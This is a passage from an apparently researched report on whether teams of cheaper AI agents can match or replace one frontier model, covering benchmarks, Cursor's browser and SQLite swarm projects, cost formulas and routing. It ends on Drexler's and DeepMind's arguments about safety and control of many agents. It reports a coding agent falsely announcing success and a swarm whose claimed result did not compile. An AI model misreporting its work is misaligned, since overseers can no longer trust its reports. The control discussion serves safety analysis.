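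*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for small models. It tested a team of four agents, all using Qwen3-8B. A coordinator planned the work for three workers, one to search the web, one to write and run code and one to read files. The study compared this team with single agents that had the same tools. In the results below, the main agent could think before acting in every case.

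| Test | Team of 8B models | One 8B agent | One 32B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: assistant tasks that need tools | 23.0% | 21.8% | 23.0% |
| AIME: competition mathematics | 55.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA: graduate-level science | 58.6% | 45.5% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue: chained facts | 14.0% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 4.0% | 3.0% | 6.5% |

The team matched a model four times the size on GAIA and beat it on AIME, though by only six problems out of 60. The two did not use equal computation, but the large model seems to have used more, since on the same hardware the 32B agent averaged 34.3 seconds per question and the small team averaged 8.5.

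Teamwork may not explain these results. The coordinator never called on a worker for the mathematics problems, and did so only five times across the 198 science questions. These are the two tests where the team most clearly beat a single agent of the same size, so most of the benefit must have come from something else. The team kept a structured memory, a short record of the plan, the steps taken and their results, which the coordinator read before each move. The single agents reread their whole history instead. When Żywot and colleagues removed the memory, the team's AIME score fell to 36.7 per cent, below that of the single 8B agent. A fairer test would have compared the team with a 32B agent that had the same kind of memory.

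A third study, *Rethinking Scale* (Wang and Brorsson, 2026), found little benefit from teams of small models. It tested 27 models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 20 sets of financial tasks. Each model ran in three setups: without tools, as a single agent with tools, and as a team of three specialists under a supervisor. Single agents had the best balance of quality and cost. Teams used about 14,600 tokens per task, compared with about 8,000 for single agents, but their answers were barely better than those of the models without tools.

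Reliability fell as the systems became more complicated. The plain models returned a valid answer 99.7 per cent of the time, single agents 79.9 per cent and teams 72.0 per cent. Supervisor agents often failed to hand over work properly, or at all. Managing other agents evidently requires its own minimum level of capability, which some of these models lacked. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, failed on most tasks when it had to act as an agent.

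The comparison in this study also depends on whether the measure is tokens or energy. A team used 1.8 times as many tokens as a single agent. But multiplying Wang and Brorsson's figures for energy per token by the number of tokens gives about 8.2 joules per task for a single agent and 7.6 for a team, so the team used slightly less energy. They tested no large model, however, so their results can't show whether a small agent with tools could replace one.

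The results of the other two studies conflict partly because they tested different things. Wunderlich and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, many of which depend on knowledge, and gave the models no way to look anything up. A fact missing from the small model is probably missing from five copies of it too. Żywot and colleagues let their models search. Asked about the castle, Qwen3-8B without tools answered the Tower of London. With five searches, it found that the band, Danko Jones, came from Toronto, and answered Casa Loma. Their large model was also only four times the size of the small one, compared with nearly nine times in the Llama test, and Qwen3 is a newer model that can reason at length.

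The studies also disagree about where a stronger model helps most. In Wunderlich and colleagues' layered teams, large models proposing answers with a small model combining them scored 69.6 per cent, while small proposers with a large combiner scored 52.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues also found that strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator. Żywot and colleagues found the opposite on GAIA, where workers with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters gave almost identical results. Their workers mainly ran searches and short programs while the coordinator did the reasoning, whereas workers in the other two studies also had to reason. A buyer who can afford only one strong model should probably use it for the role that requires the most difficult reasoning.

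### Paying for a wider search

Sometimes the purpose of using a team is to spend more on a task. In the research system that Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 planned an investigation and sent several Claude Sonnet 4 agents to search at the same time. On the company's internal test, the system scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

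Anthropic didn't match the budgets, and its engineers say that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ..." On BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information online, token use alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. This is a correlation, but it fits the engineers' explanation. But moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

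A broad search can also produce more text than fits in a single agent's context window, in which case the assumption of perfect context fails. Anthropic's lead agent had a window of 200,000 tokens, and each search agent had its own window and returned only what seemed important. Searching in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent, which may matter more to a user than the cost. At the time, Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for the method because it has fewer parts that agents can work on independently.

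The company's first versions sometimes started 50 agents for a simple question, and agents given vague instructions repeated one another's searches. The engineers reduced these problems with detailed prompts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, to divide up jobs itself. Moonshot says the model can direct up to 100 copies at once and finish some jobs up to 4.5 times as fast as it could alone. On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4 per cent and a single agent scored 60.6. But a single agent that cleared old material out of its context scored 74.9, so most of the improvement did not require a swarm.

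The controlled comparisons used models from late 2025 or earlier, and the size comparisons used even older ones. Later models may follow long contexts better, which would remove one of the main reasons to divide a task. They may also delegate better. The equal-budget studies used prompts to tell agents how to cooperate, so their results could understate how well a model trained to cooperate would do.

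## Can cheap agents build large software under a strong planner?

Dividing work among agents is most likely to help with large programs, which don't fit in one agent's context window. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried this twice in 2026. In January its agents built a web browser, and in July they rebuilt SQLite, a database program found in most phones and browsers. In some of the July runs, an expensive model planned the work and a much cheaper one wrote the code.

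### The browser project

Wilson Lin, the engineer behind both projects, began with a single agent and a plan for a browser. *Towards self-driving codebases* recounts that the agent lost track of the job and often announced success when it was far from finished. Lin then tried a group of equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file. Only one could write to the file at a time, and agents often held it too long or never released it. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, from January, reports that twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. No agent was responsible for the whole browser, so they avoided the hard problems and made small, safe changes.

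Separate roles worked better, though the first versions still had problems. In one, a single lead agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code, merged changes and decided when the job was finished. It would stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself or declare the project complete too early, and Lin concluded that it had too much to do. In the design he settled on, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a sub-planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and sends the planner a single report, including any doubts about the result. Workers don't exchange messages and have no information about the larger plan.

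This system ran for a week without human help and wrote more than a million lines of code. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with Lin, reports that about 2,000 agents were working at its peak. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they ran on GPT-5.2. That was a frontier model at the time, so the project tested the number and organisation of agents but not the use of cheap models.

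Two days after Cursor announced the browser, a pseudonymous developer reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) that none of the last 100 commits, or saved sets of changes, compiled cleanly. Code that doesn't compile can't run. Cursor soon fixed this, and Willison (2026) then built the browser and opened real pages in it. The pages were readable but had obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign beside Google's search button.

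Lin allowed some of the errors deliberately, expecting other agents to fix them within a few commits. When he had required every commit to be perfect, one typo could stop the whole system, because many agents would try to fix it at once and get in one another's way. He says the error rate stayed steady once he let small errors through. That may be sensible when hundreds of agents share a codebase, but somebody still has to produce a clean version at the end.

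The code was also hard to work with. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it in the bottom 5 per cent of the systems the firm assesses. A change would take about four times as long as in a well-made program. The firm sells the tool that produced these scores, but Cursor's Lin also wrote later that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

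embedding-shapes followed up the criticism with an experiment. Working with one agent for three days, the developer produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines, without any outside Rust libraries. Willison tried it on his own blog, and everything appeared in the right place except for one missing image. A skilled person was steering that agent throughout, whereas Cursor's system ran unattended, so this wasn't a fair race. It does suggest that most of the swarm's million lines were unnecessary for showing simple pages.

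### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

For the July experiment, described in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin returned to a task that his earlier system had struggled with. He gave the agents SQLite's 835-page manual and told them to implement all of it in the programming language Rust, without access to SQLite's source code, its tests, the compiled program or the internet.

The job is hard to divide. A database has to interpret each query, find an efficient way to answer it, keep indexes up to date, store everything in an exact file format and undo half-finished changes after a failure. A decision about one affects the others.

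Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a test suite from the SQLite project with millions of queries and their correct answers. The agents didn't know the suite existed, so they couldn't write code just to pass it. After each run, Cursor's staff read the code for shortcuts and checked that the agents had built the whole system evenly, including parts the tests don't reach.

The planners and workers formed the same kind of tree as in the browser project. Lin thinks the tree helps mainly by keeping each agent's context short, and less by letting agents work in parallel. A planner never fills its context with details of the code, and a worker can use all of its context on one narrow piece. This fits the finding from equal-budget studies that dividing the work helps once a single agent starts to lose track, but Lin didn't test his explanation directly.

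He tried four mixes of models, each under both the old system and a redesigned one. The table shows the cost of each mix under the redesigned system. It also includes two runs in which Cursor used only a frontier model, whose costs come from a chart in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

| Planner and worker | Total cost | Final score |
|---|---|---|
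| Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 in both roles | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | $5,153 | Graded informally |
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $10,565 | 100% |
| Fable 5 alone | $20,057 | Graded informally |

After four hours, the four main mixes had passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests under the new system and between 11 and 77 per cent under the old one. These scores are a poor ranking of the models, because the agents chose their own order of work. Some spent hours building foundations and passed almost no tests until late in the run, while others finished one area early and then stalled. With more time, all four mixes reached 100 per cent under the new system.

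### Where the money went

In the cheapest run, the Opus planner used only a small fraction of the tokens but cost about $928, roughly two thirds of the bill. The Composer workers cost $411. The GPT-5.5 run spent about $1,192 on planning and $9,373 on workers, so the workers accounted for about 97 per cent of the difference between the two bills.

The Decoder attributes the gap between the workers' bills almost entirely to the price per token, but its own figures point to token use as a second cause. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, and the run with Opus and Composer used 2.6 billion. Workers accounted for at least 69 per cent of the tokens in every run, so the GPT-5.5 workers used between four and eight times as many tokens as the cheaper Composer workers, at between three and six times the average price. Had they used as few tokens as the Composer workers, they would have cost between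 $1,150 and $2,400.

Using Fable 5, a stronger planner than Opus 4.8, didn't lower the total cost. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token, but it used so few tokens that its planning cost slightly less. However, the Composer workers under Fable 5 used several times as many tokens as those under Opus. Perhaps Fable 5's plans left more for the workers to sort out, but Lin describes only one run of each mix, so the difference could be chance.

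The workers in the two mixed runs were cheap but not especially weak. They ran on Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, which costs $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. The Decoder reports that it scores about as well on benchmarks as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. That makes it closer to a Sherman than to an A11. The experiment shows that a good, inexpensive model can carry out a frontier model's plans. It doesn't show that a large number of poor models could.

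### Coordination failures and their remedies

The two Grok 4.5 runs are the best evidence on the effect of organisation, because they used the same model for the same task under different systems. Cursor stopped the run under the old system after less than two hours, when it was clearly getting worse.

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | about 970 |
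| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same passage and the software that stores the code can't combine their versions. The old run had roughly one conflict for every commit. If the new run kept up its early pace, it made about 1,900 commits in four hours, so as many as half of them could have involved a conflict. Much of the improvement therefore came from the agents making far fewer changes. Lin thinks most of the old run's commits were wasted on agents redoing and undoing one another's work. This would have led to still more conflicts, since each repair could itself conflict with another agent's change.

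Some of the trouble began with the planners. Two planners, unaware of each other, would design the same component differently, which is why the old run had three separate SQL packages. Cursor fixed this by instructing planners to make design decisions themselves instead of passing them down, and to check that no two branches of the tree are deciding the same question.

Planners that did know about each other could still disagree and keep reversing each other's changes to the same files. Software for merging code can't settle a disagreement about design. In the new system, agents write their decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision contains a reference to the document, and the compiler checks that reference. If two documents contradict each other, a separate agent reconciles them, and the decision reaches the code that relies on it through the references.

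Lin changed his mind about who should resolve merge conflicts. The browser system originally had an agent that checked and merged everything, but hundreds of workers had to queue behind it. He removed it, believing workers could handle conflicts themselves. By July he had found that they did this badly, tending to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. The new system calls in a neutral agent only when two changes conflict, so the rest of the work doesn't wait.

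Very large files made collisions more likely. Many agents each added a little code to the same file, and none was responsible for keeping it short. In the old run, 1,173 agents touched the most contested file. Workers can now flag a file as too big, and the system then blocks changes to it while another agent splits it.

Agents can also be too cautious. They had learned from working on people's projects to leave core code alone, even when it needed to change. Cursor now lets an agent break code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design stops compiling, and each agent that hits the error can read the comment and update its own part.

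Cursor also built its own version control system, the software that records and combines changes, because the standard tool, Git, couldn't keep up with hundreds of agents. The new system can handle about 1,000 commits a second, but that speed can't explain the better Grok result, since the new run averaged about eight a minute. The system probably helped because every change passes through it, so it can detect collisions early and block oversized files.

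Another addition was the Field Guide, a folder of notes that the agents write for one another. Every new agent receives its index at the start, and a line limit forces the agents to keep only what is useful. A developer writing as kiankyars (2026), who had parallel agents build a small SQLite-like database, also found shared notes essential but reported that the documentation grew enormous, a problem the line limit is meant to prevent.

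Cursor introduced many of these changes together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. But it shows that the same model can succeed or fail at the same job depending on how its developers organise it.

### Reviewers with different blind spots

A mistake in an early piece of code can spread as later work builds on it, so the swarm also needs reviewers. Cursor tried showing some reviewers everything the worker had written on the way to its answer, others only the result, and others only the codebase. It also used reviewers that ran on different models or were told to behave differently.

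Reviewers are likely to miss different things depending on what they can see. A reviewer that reads the worker's reasoning can catch a misunderstood instruction, but may accept the faulty reasoning. One that sees only the codebase can notice that a function already exists elsewhere, but doesn't have the worker's instructions.

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30 per cent of mistakes. If they miss mistakes independently, only 2.7 per cent get past all three. If they all miss the same ones, 30 per cent get through, and the second and third reviews are a waste of money. Correlated errors limit voting in the same way.

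Lin says that no single kind of review caught everything but they worked well together, and he suspects they were a major reason for the quality of the runs. He doesn't report how many mistakes each kind found. There is still a good argument for paying for several kinds, because checking code costs much less than writing it.

### What the experiment leaves open

No run used Composer 2.5 for both planning and work, so the experiment can't show that a frontier planner was necessary. The Grok 4.5 run is a reason to doubt that it was. Grok 4.5, which Lin calls a cost-efficient frontier model, filled both roles for $1,928 and passed every test. A cheap planner might have done just as well, or its bad decisions might have raised worker costs by far more than it saved.

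The comparison with a frontier model working alone is weaker still. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by themselves mainly to see what they would cost, and Lin draws no conclusions about the quality of their work. The GPT-5.5 run, which was formally graded, was also a swarm. The widely quoted eightfold saving therefore comes from comparing two swarms that used different models, and gives little evidence about whether a swarm beats one good agent.

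Every mix reached 100 per cent, so the final scores don't distinguish them either. VibeSQL, another database written entirely by AI agents, also lists a perfect score on sqllogictest and more than 215,000 lines of Rust. This test suite checks whether a query returns the right rows. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) points out that the suite doesn't cover recovery from crashes, heavy use by several programs at once or the interface through which other software calls SQLite.

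Cursor published one of its databases, minisqlite. According to that commentary, minisqlite has no command-line tool, no file locks to stop two programs from damaging the same data, and no C interface, which most software uses to talk to SQLite. These gaps matter a great deal to anyone who wants to replace SQLite, though Cursor didn't set out to do that.

The published code also comes from the run with Opus 4.8 alone, so outsiders can't use it to judge what the Composer workers wrote. Lin reports that the mixed Opus run needed only 4,645 lines of "engine code", down from 19,013 under the old system. The public version has about 200,000 lines and 5,650 tests. The two line counts presumably cover different things, but the gap is so large that it is hard to know what the smaller one measures.

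SQLite was also a convenient choice because its developers have refined the manual over many years, and it answers most of the questions a planner would otherwise have to settle. Lin's instructions for the browser project were looser. He told those agents to implement the web's published standards, and some worked at length on features that hardly anyone uses. He also hadn't said which outside libraries they could use, so they imported existing page-layout code when he had meant them to write their own. SQLite's source code is also public, and the models had very likely seen it in training, even though they couldn't look at it during the runs.

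Cursor had a commercial interest in the result. It sells Composer 2.5 and sets its price, and Lin also calls Grok 4.5 "our" model, after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company. The three cheapest runs all used one of these two models for their workers. The prompts may also have suited some models better than others. Cursor wanted to test GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model went into runaway spirals that no other model produced, and the team had no time to adjust the prompts for it.

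### Other large rewrites

Other developers tried similar projects before and after Cursor's SQLite experiment, but gave their agents more help than Cursor did. In *Grit*, Chacon (2026), a co-founder of GitHub, describes having agents rewrite Git in Rust, with the goal of passing Git's suite of more than 42,000 tests. After a few months and a few billion tokens, the new version passed over 99 per cent of the suite. Chacon had skipped some parts he didn't think worth recreating.

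He still warns people not to rely on it. Nobody had used it for real work, some operations were extremely slow, and he thought it would likely do the wrong thing and perhaps corrupt data. Git's test suite is one of the more thorough in existence, so his warning suggests that a perfect score on sqllogictest may not show that software is reliable either.

The closest later parallel to Cursor's experiment comes from Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and AI models. In *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*, Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) describe using more than 2,000 agents over two weeks to translate the company's coding agent into Rust. The work took about 229 billion tokens, over 200 billion of them from GLM-5.3, an open model.

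A root agent divided the job and wrote none of the product's code. Each task then went to a planner, a coder, a reviewer and a verifier that ran the tests on a fresh machine. The reviewer used a different model from the coder and looked for reasons the change was wrong. If the code failed review or testing, it went back to the coder.

This is better evidence for cheap models than the SQLite experiment in one respect, because an open model did most of the work and may have done the planning too. People also use the result, whereas minisqlite is a research exercise. But the agents had the original program, so they could run the old and new versions side by side and compare their screen output, which is a much better check than a manual. Even so, Thomas and colleagues found most of the remaining bugs by using the new version. Prime Intellect sells access to GLM-5.3 and the test machines, so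 it had a commercial reason to publicise the project.

Some developers have paid for a frontier model to do this kind of job. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of a prerelease Fable 5 did most of the work of translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Going by Cursor's figures, cheaper workers might have saved most of that money, but a million-line translation leaves far more room for mistakes that no test catches.

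## Which option costs less per finished task?

The cheaper workers in Cursor's database project saved thousands of dollars and still reached a perfect test score. Usually, though, a cheaper model fails more often, so the buyer has to compare the cost per finished task, which can differ greatly from the price per token or the cost of one attempt.

### From tokens to finished tasks

The cost of an attempt depends on both the price of tokens and how many the agent uses. At the prices for Cursor's Composer 2.5, an attempt in which the agent reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $1.25. If the agent keeps repeating steps and uses eight times as many tokens, the attempt costs $10.

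*LLMRouterBench* (2026) lists what flagship models of 2025 cost on ten benchmarks. Google's Gemini Flash cost $111 in all and a Claude 4 model cost $230. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Flash cost $71 and Claude only $24, presumably because Flash wrote much longer answers. (The table's label says dollars per million tokens, but the figures add up across benchmarks, as only total spending would.)

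If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a buyer needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore divide the cost of an attempt by its success rate. With a reliable checker that costs c per attempt, and an attempt that costs a, this becomes

cost per success = (a + c) / p

Suppose a cheaper model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, while a frontier model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If checking is free, a success costs an average of $5 with the cheaper model and $5.56 with the frontier model. If each attempt costs $0.50 to check, those averages rise to $7.50 and $6.11. The cheaper model's average rises more because it needs five checks per success, while the frontier model needs about 1.1. The frontier model costs less per success if a check costs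 more than about 14 cents.

Human review costs far more than that. If a programmer spends $15 worth of time reading each attempt, each success costs $80 with the cheaper model and $22.22 with the frontier model. Even if the cheaper model were free, each success would still cost $75 in review time.

Automatic tests change this because a team pays to write them only once, however many attempts fail. Tests that cost $2,000 to write add $20 to the cost of each task if there are 100 tasks, but only 20 cents if there are 10,000. Cheap models therefore suit large volumes of work that one set of tests can check.

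Like the coverage formula, this formula applies to one task at a time, and the cost is infinite if the model can never solve that task. Erol and colleagues therefore compare the model with a human expert on each problem and use whichever is cheaper. With an expert as the fallback, the expected cost of a competition mathematics problem was $15.33 using a small Llama model and $2.85 using OpenAI's o1, which costs much more per token. For adding two-digit numbers, o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small Llama. These models are old, but the same split between easy and hard work makes it worth having both a cheap model and an expensive one.

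### Undetected errors and delay

Wrong answers that get past the checker add to the bill. If the checker passes every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, and each undetected error does D dollars of damage, the average cost of an accepted answer is

(a + c + f(1 − p)D) / (p + f(1 − p))

With the same two models, $0.50 checks and a checker that passes 5 per cent of wrong answers, an accepted answer from the cheaper model costs $6.25 instead of $7.50, before counting any damage from errors. The cost falls only because some wrong answers are accepted, which ends the search early. About 17 per cent of the cheaper model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 0.6 per cent of the frontier model's. At $20 of damage per error, an accepted answer costs $9.58 from the cheaper model and $6.19 from the frontier model. At $1,000 per error, the figures are $173 and $11.60, so token prices hardly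 matter.

Failed attempts also take time. If attempts run one after another and each causes a delay worth $1, that dollar is added to the checking cost in the formula. With a perfect checker again, a success then costs $12.50 from the cheaper model and $7.22 from the frontier model. The buyer could avoid the wait by running ten cheap attempts at once. This gives an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single frontier attempt, but costs $15 with checking, compared with $5.50 for the frontier attempt. The frontier model's advantage would shrink if each of its attempts took much longer.

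### Microsoft's comparison

Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI frontier model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper and widely used model from Anthropic. The agents had to update code to newer versions of Java or SPFx, a toolkit for extending Microsoft's SharePoint. Each model ran five times in each setting, and the costs per run are based on GitHub Copilot's prices.

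| Upgrade task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Java 8 to 25, no added guidance | 76% at $1.68 | 93% at $8.59 |
| Java 8 to 25, with migration guidance | 97% at $12.71 | 93% at $67.33 |
| SPFx to 1.22.0, with a command-line instruction | 98% at $1.03 | 98% at $2.49 |
| SPFx 1.21.1 to 1.22.2, with guidance | 98% at $0.92 | 99% at $5.14 |

The guidance for the Java upgrade raised Sonnet's score above Astra's but made Sonnet's runs more than seven times as expensive. It raised Astra's cost almost eightfold and left its rounded score unchanged. The relevant comparison for a team choosing between them for this task is therefore Sonnet with guidance against Astra without it. Sonnet, nominally the cheaper model, then costs $4.12 more per run and scores four points higher.

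The percentages are quality scores against a list of criteria, not success rates, so they don't belong in the formula. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (July 2026), a guide by the same developer, explains how to build such scores. An AI judge marks each item on a checklist as passed, failed or skipped, and ordinary code works out the total. An agent that passed 49 of 50 checks in every run would score 98 per cent, even if the check it always failed was whether the program starts and none of its runs were usable.

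The judge can also be wrong, especially about a toolkit unfamiliar to both it and the agent. One small judge model at Microsoft couldn't reliably identify whether a project used the latest version of a package, so the team had to write a separate tool to compare version numbers.

Five runs are enough to show a large difference, such as 76 versus 93 per cent, but Microsoft says a one-point gap would need more testing. It also points out that an overall quality score doesn't measure the risk of destructive actions.

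Astra's higher price is worth paying if its better score saves enough of a programmer's time. On the Java task without guidance, Astra cost $6.91 more per run and scored 17 points higher. If a programmer costs a dollar a minute, Astra would have to save about seven minutes of repairs to make up the difference, which seems likely with a gap that large. On the last SPFx task, it scored one point higher and would have to save about four minutes. On the Java task with guidance, Astra cost $54.62 more and scored lower.

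### Sending easy work to the cheaper model

Routing means sending each task to the cheapest model likely to do it well enough. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a small program, called a router, that predicts which model that is before any model starts the task. The alternative is to let the cheaper model try every task once and send the ones it fails to the frontier model.

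Trying the cheaper model first doesn't always save money. In the running example with a reliable checker, its attempt and the check together cost $1.50. The cheaper model succeeds a fifth of the time, which avoids paying $6.11 for a success from the frontier model. That saves an average of $1.22 per task, so the buyer loses 28 cents. If the cheaper model succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the average cost would fall to $2.72. The real saving would be somewhat smaller, because the tasks it fails tend to be harder for the frontier model too.

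A router avoids the wasted attempts but can send a task to the wrong model. Suppose 70 of 100 tasks are easy and 30 are hard. The cheaper model succeeds 90 per cent of the time on easy tasks but only 5 per cent of the time on hard ones, and the frontier model succeeds 90 per cent of the time on both. Attempts and checks cost the same as before.

| Who does the 100 tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Cheaper model only | $1,017 |
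| Frontier model only | $611 |
| Router that is always right | $300 |
| Router that misjudges a tenth of each kind | $403 |

Sending an easy task to the frontier model wastes $4.44, while leaving a hard one with the cheaper model wastes $23.89. The router should therefore choose the frontier model whenever the estimated chance that a task is hard is above about 16 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts the cheaper model can make would reduce the loss on hard tasks and raise that threshold.

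The tenfold saving in the title of *Smart Model Routing* comes from a worked example, and the paper doesn't claim to have measured it on real traffic. It reports that one company's most expensive model may cost 10 to 100 times as much as its cheapest. Even at 100 times, a tenfold saving requires sending about 91 per cent of the work to the cheap model, assuming tasks of equal length. That might be realistic for customer support or document sorting, which are among the paper's intended uses, but less so for a team whose tasks are mostly hard.

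By Microsoft's measurements, Astra would do one run each of the unguided Java upgrade and the two SPFx tasks for $16.22, with an average score of 96.7 per cent. Using Astra for Java and Sonnet for the SPFx tasks would cost $10.54 and score 96.3 per cent. Sonnet alone would cost $3.63 and score 90.7 per cent. Routing the tasks between the two models therefore saves about a third of the cost of using Astra alone and lowers the score by 0.4 points, but this split was chosen with the results already known, and the saving ignores the cost of running a router.

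With guidance on the Java task, Sonnet beat Astra or came within a point of it in every comparison, so a router would have been unnecessary. Microsoft also argues that one default model can be worth a slightly higher price because developers have only one workflow to learn and support.

### How long an answer lasts

These comparisons go out of date quickly. Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching various scores on five benchmarks of science, mathematics and games. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

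The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66 per cent a quarter, and slows to 32 per cent after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A buyer whose task only the newest model can do may therefore save a great deal by waiting a few months, if the task isn't urgent.

Staying with the same model saves little over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the price of a given model fell only about 7 per cent a year. The price per token for a given level of capability fell about 40 per cent a year, because companies released better models at prices close to those of the old ones. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, and none came in the first seven months of 2026.

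Forty per cent a year is far less than 13-fold, partly because Zhu measures list prices per token across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a score, which may also use fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the results can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure because the token counts all came from the summer of 2026 and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier.

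*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a method closer to Epoch's and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. The evidence was weakest for the benchmark most like an agent's job, which tests fixing real software issues. The estimated fall there was 4.7-fold, but the data were also consistent with no fall. Buyers of coding agents should therefore treat the larger figures with some caution.

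Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This is compatible with falling prices because the newest models did much more reasoning for each answer. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the best model becomes ten times as expensive to run. Last year's best performance therefore gets cheaper even as the best model gets more expensive, so buyers face the same choice again with more capable models.

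Lower prices don't guarantee lower bills either. *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up* (2026), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, gives an example in which the price of a unit of AI work falls from $1 to 10 cents, but the job grows from one unit to 50, so the bill rises from $1 to $5. Uber's chief technology officer said in April that the company had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, after a coding agent spread among its engineers.

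Checking may not get cheaper as fast as the models do. If both models in the running example became 13 times cheaper but a check still cost $0.50, a success would cost $2.88 with the weaker model and $0.98 with the stronger one, and checking would make up more than half of that $0.98. The stronger model's advantage would grow from $1.39 to $1.90 per success, even though the gap between the two models' prices per attempt would shrink from $4 to $0.31.

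## Is a group of weaker agents safer than one strong model?

Besides cost, safety is another possible reason to use many cheaper agents. Some AI safety researchers hope a group of limited agents would be easier to control than one very capable model, while others think a group brings dangers of its own. A fair comparison has to cover how often a system does something harmful and how much harm it can do each time. A weaker agent can usually do less harm each time, but there is little evidence that it does something harmful less often.

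### The case for many limited agents

Drexler (2019) made the fullest early case for a group in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that developers could build a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do everything a single superintelligent agent could. Drexler concluded that nobody needs to build such an agent, which many writers on AI risk had imagined improving itself until it surpassed people at almost everything, then pursuing its own goals.

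He thought this would give developers more ways to keep AI safe. They can test each component separately, limit the information it receives and reset it to an earlier state. They can also keep spare components and monitor how the components work together. Developers can do all of this without understanding how a component works inside, which is a great advantage with AI models.

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its bills. One reads invoices, another compares them with orders, and a third prepares payments. If only the third can access the bank account, and it can pay only approved suppliers, a forged invoice can do limited damage. The agents exchange short messages that an auditor can read. If the invoice reader starts making mistakes, the company can replace just that agent. A single agent with access to the email, the orders and the bank account could make a much more expensive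 mistake.

Drexler also expected a group to provide independent checks. Engineers who design complicated systems compare rival proposals and ask outsiders to look for faults, and different AI services could do the same with one another's proposals. These checks depend on the services being different, because copies of one general agent, with the same knowledge and goals, might all approve the same bad proposal.

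These arguments support limiting an agent's tasks more than they support using weak models. Drexler expected some services to far exceed human ability, and a superb translator may be unable to do anything else. But most agents today are general models that developers have given a narrow job through written instructions. The invoice reader can probably also write software, and its instructions don't remove that ability. The company therefore protects itself by withholding tools and passwords, and it could withhold the same things from a frontier model.

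Drexler acknowledged that services could help criminals, or help someone build the kind of agent he wanted to avoid. Connected services might also start to behave like a single agent that nobody had designed. He concluded that a world of services would make powerful agents easier to control but would not solve the problem.

### Abilities that no member has

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear as a patchwork of connected agents, none of which is general by itself. By AGI they mean a system able to do any task that people routinely do. Frontier models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses have a reason to buy cheaper specialists and software that directs work to them.

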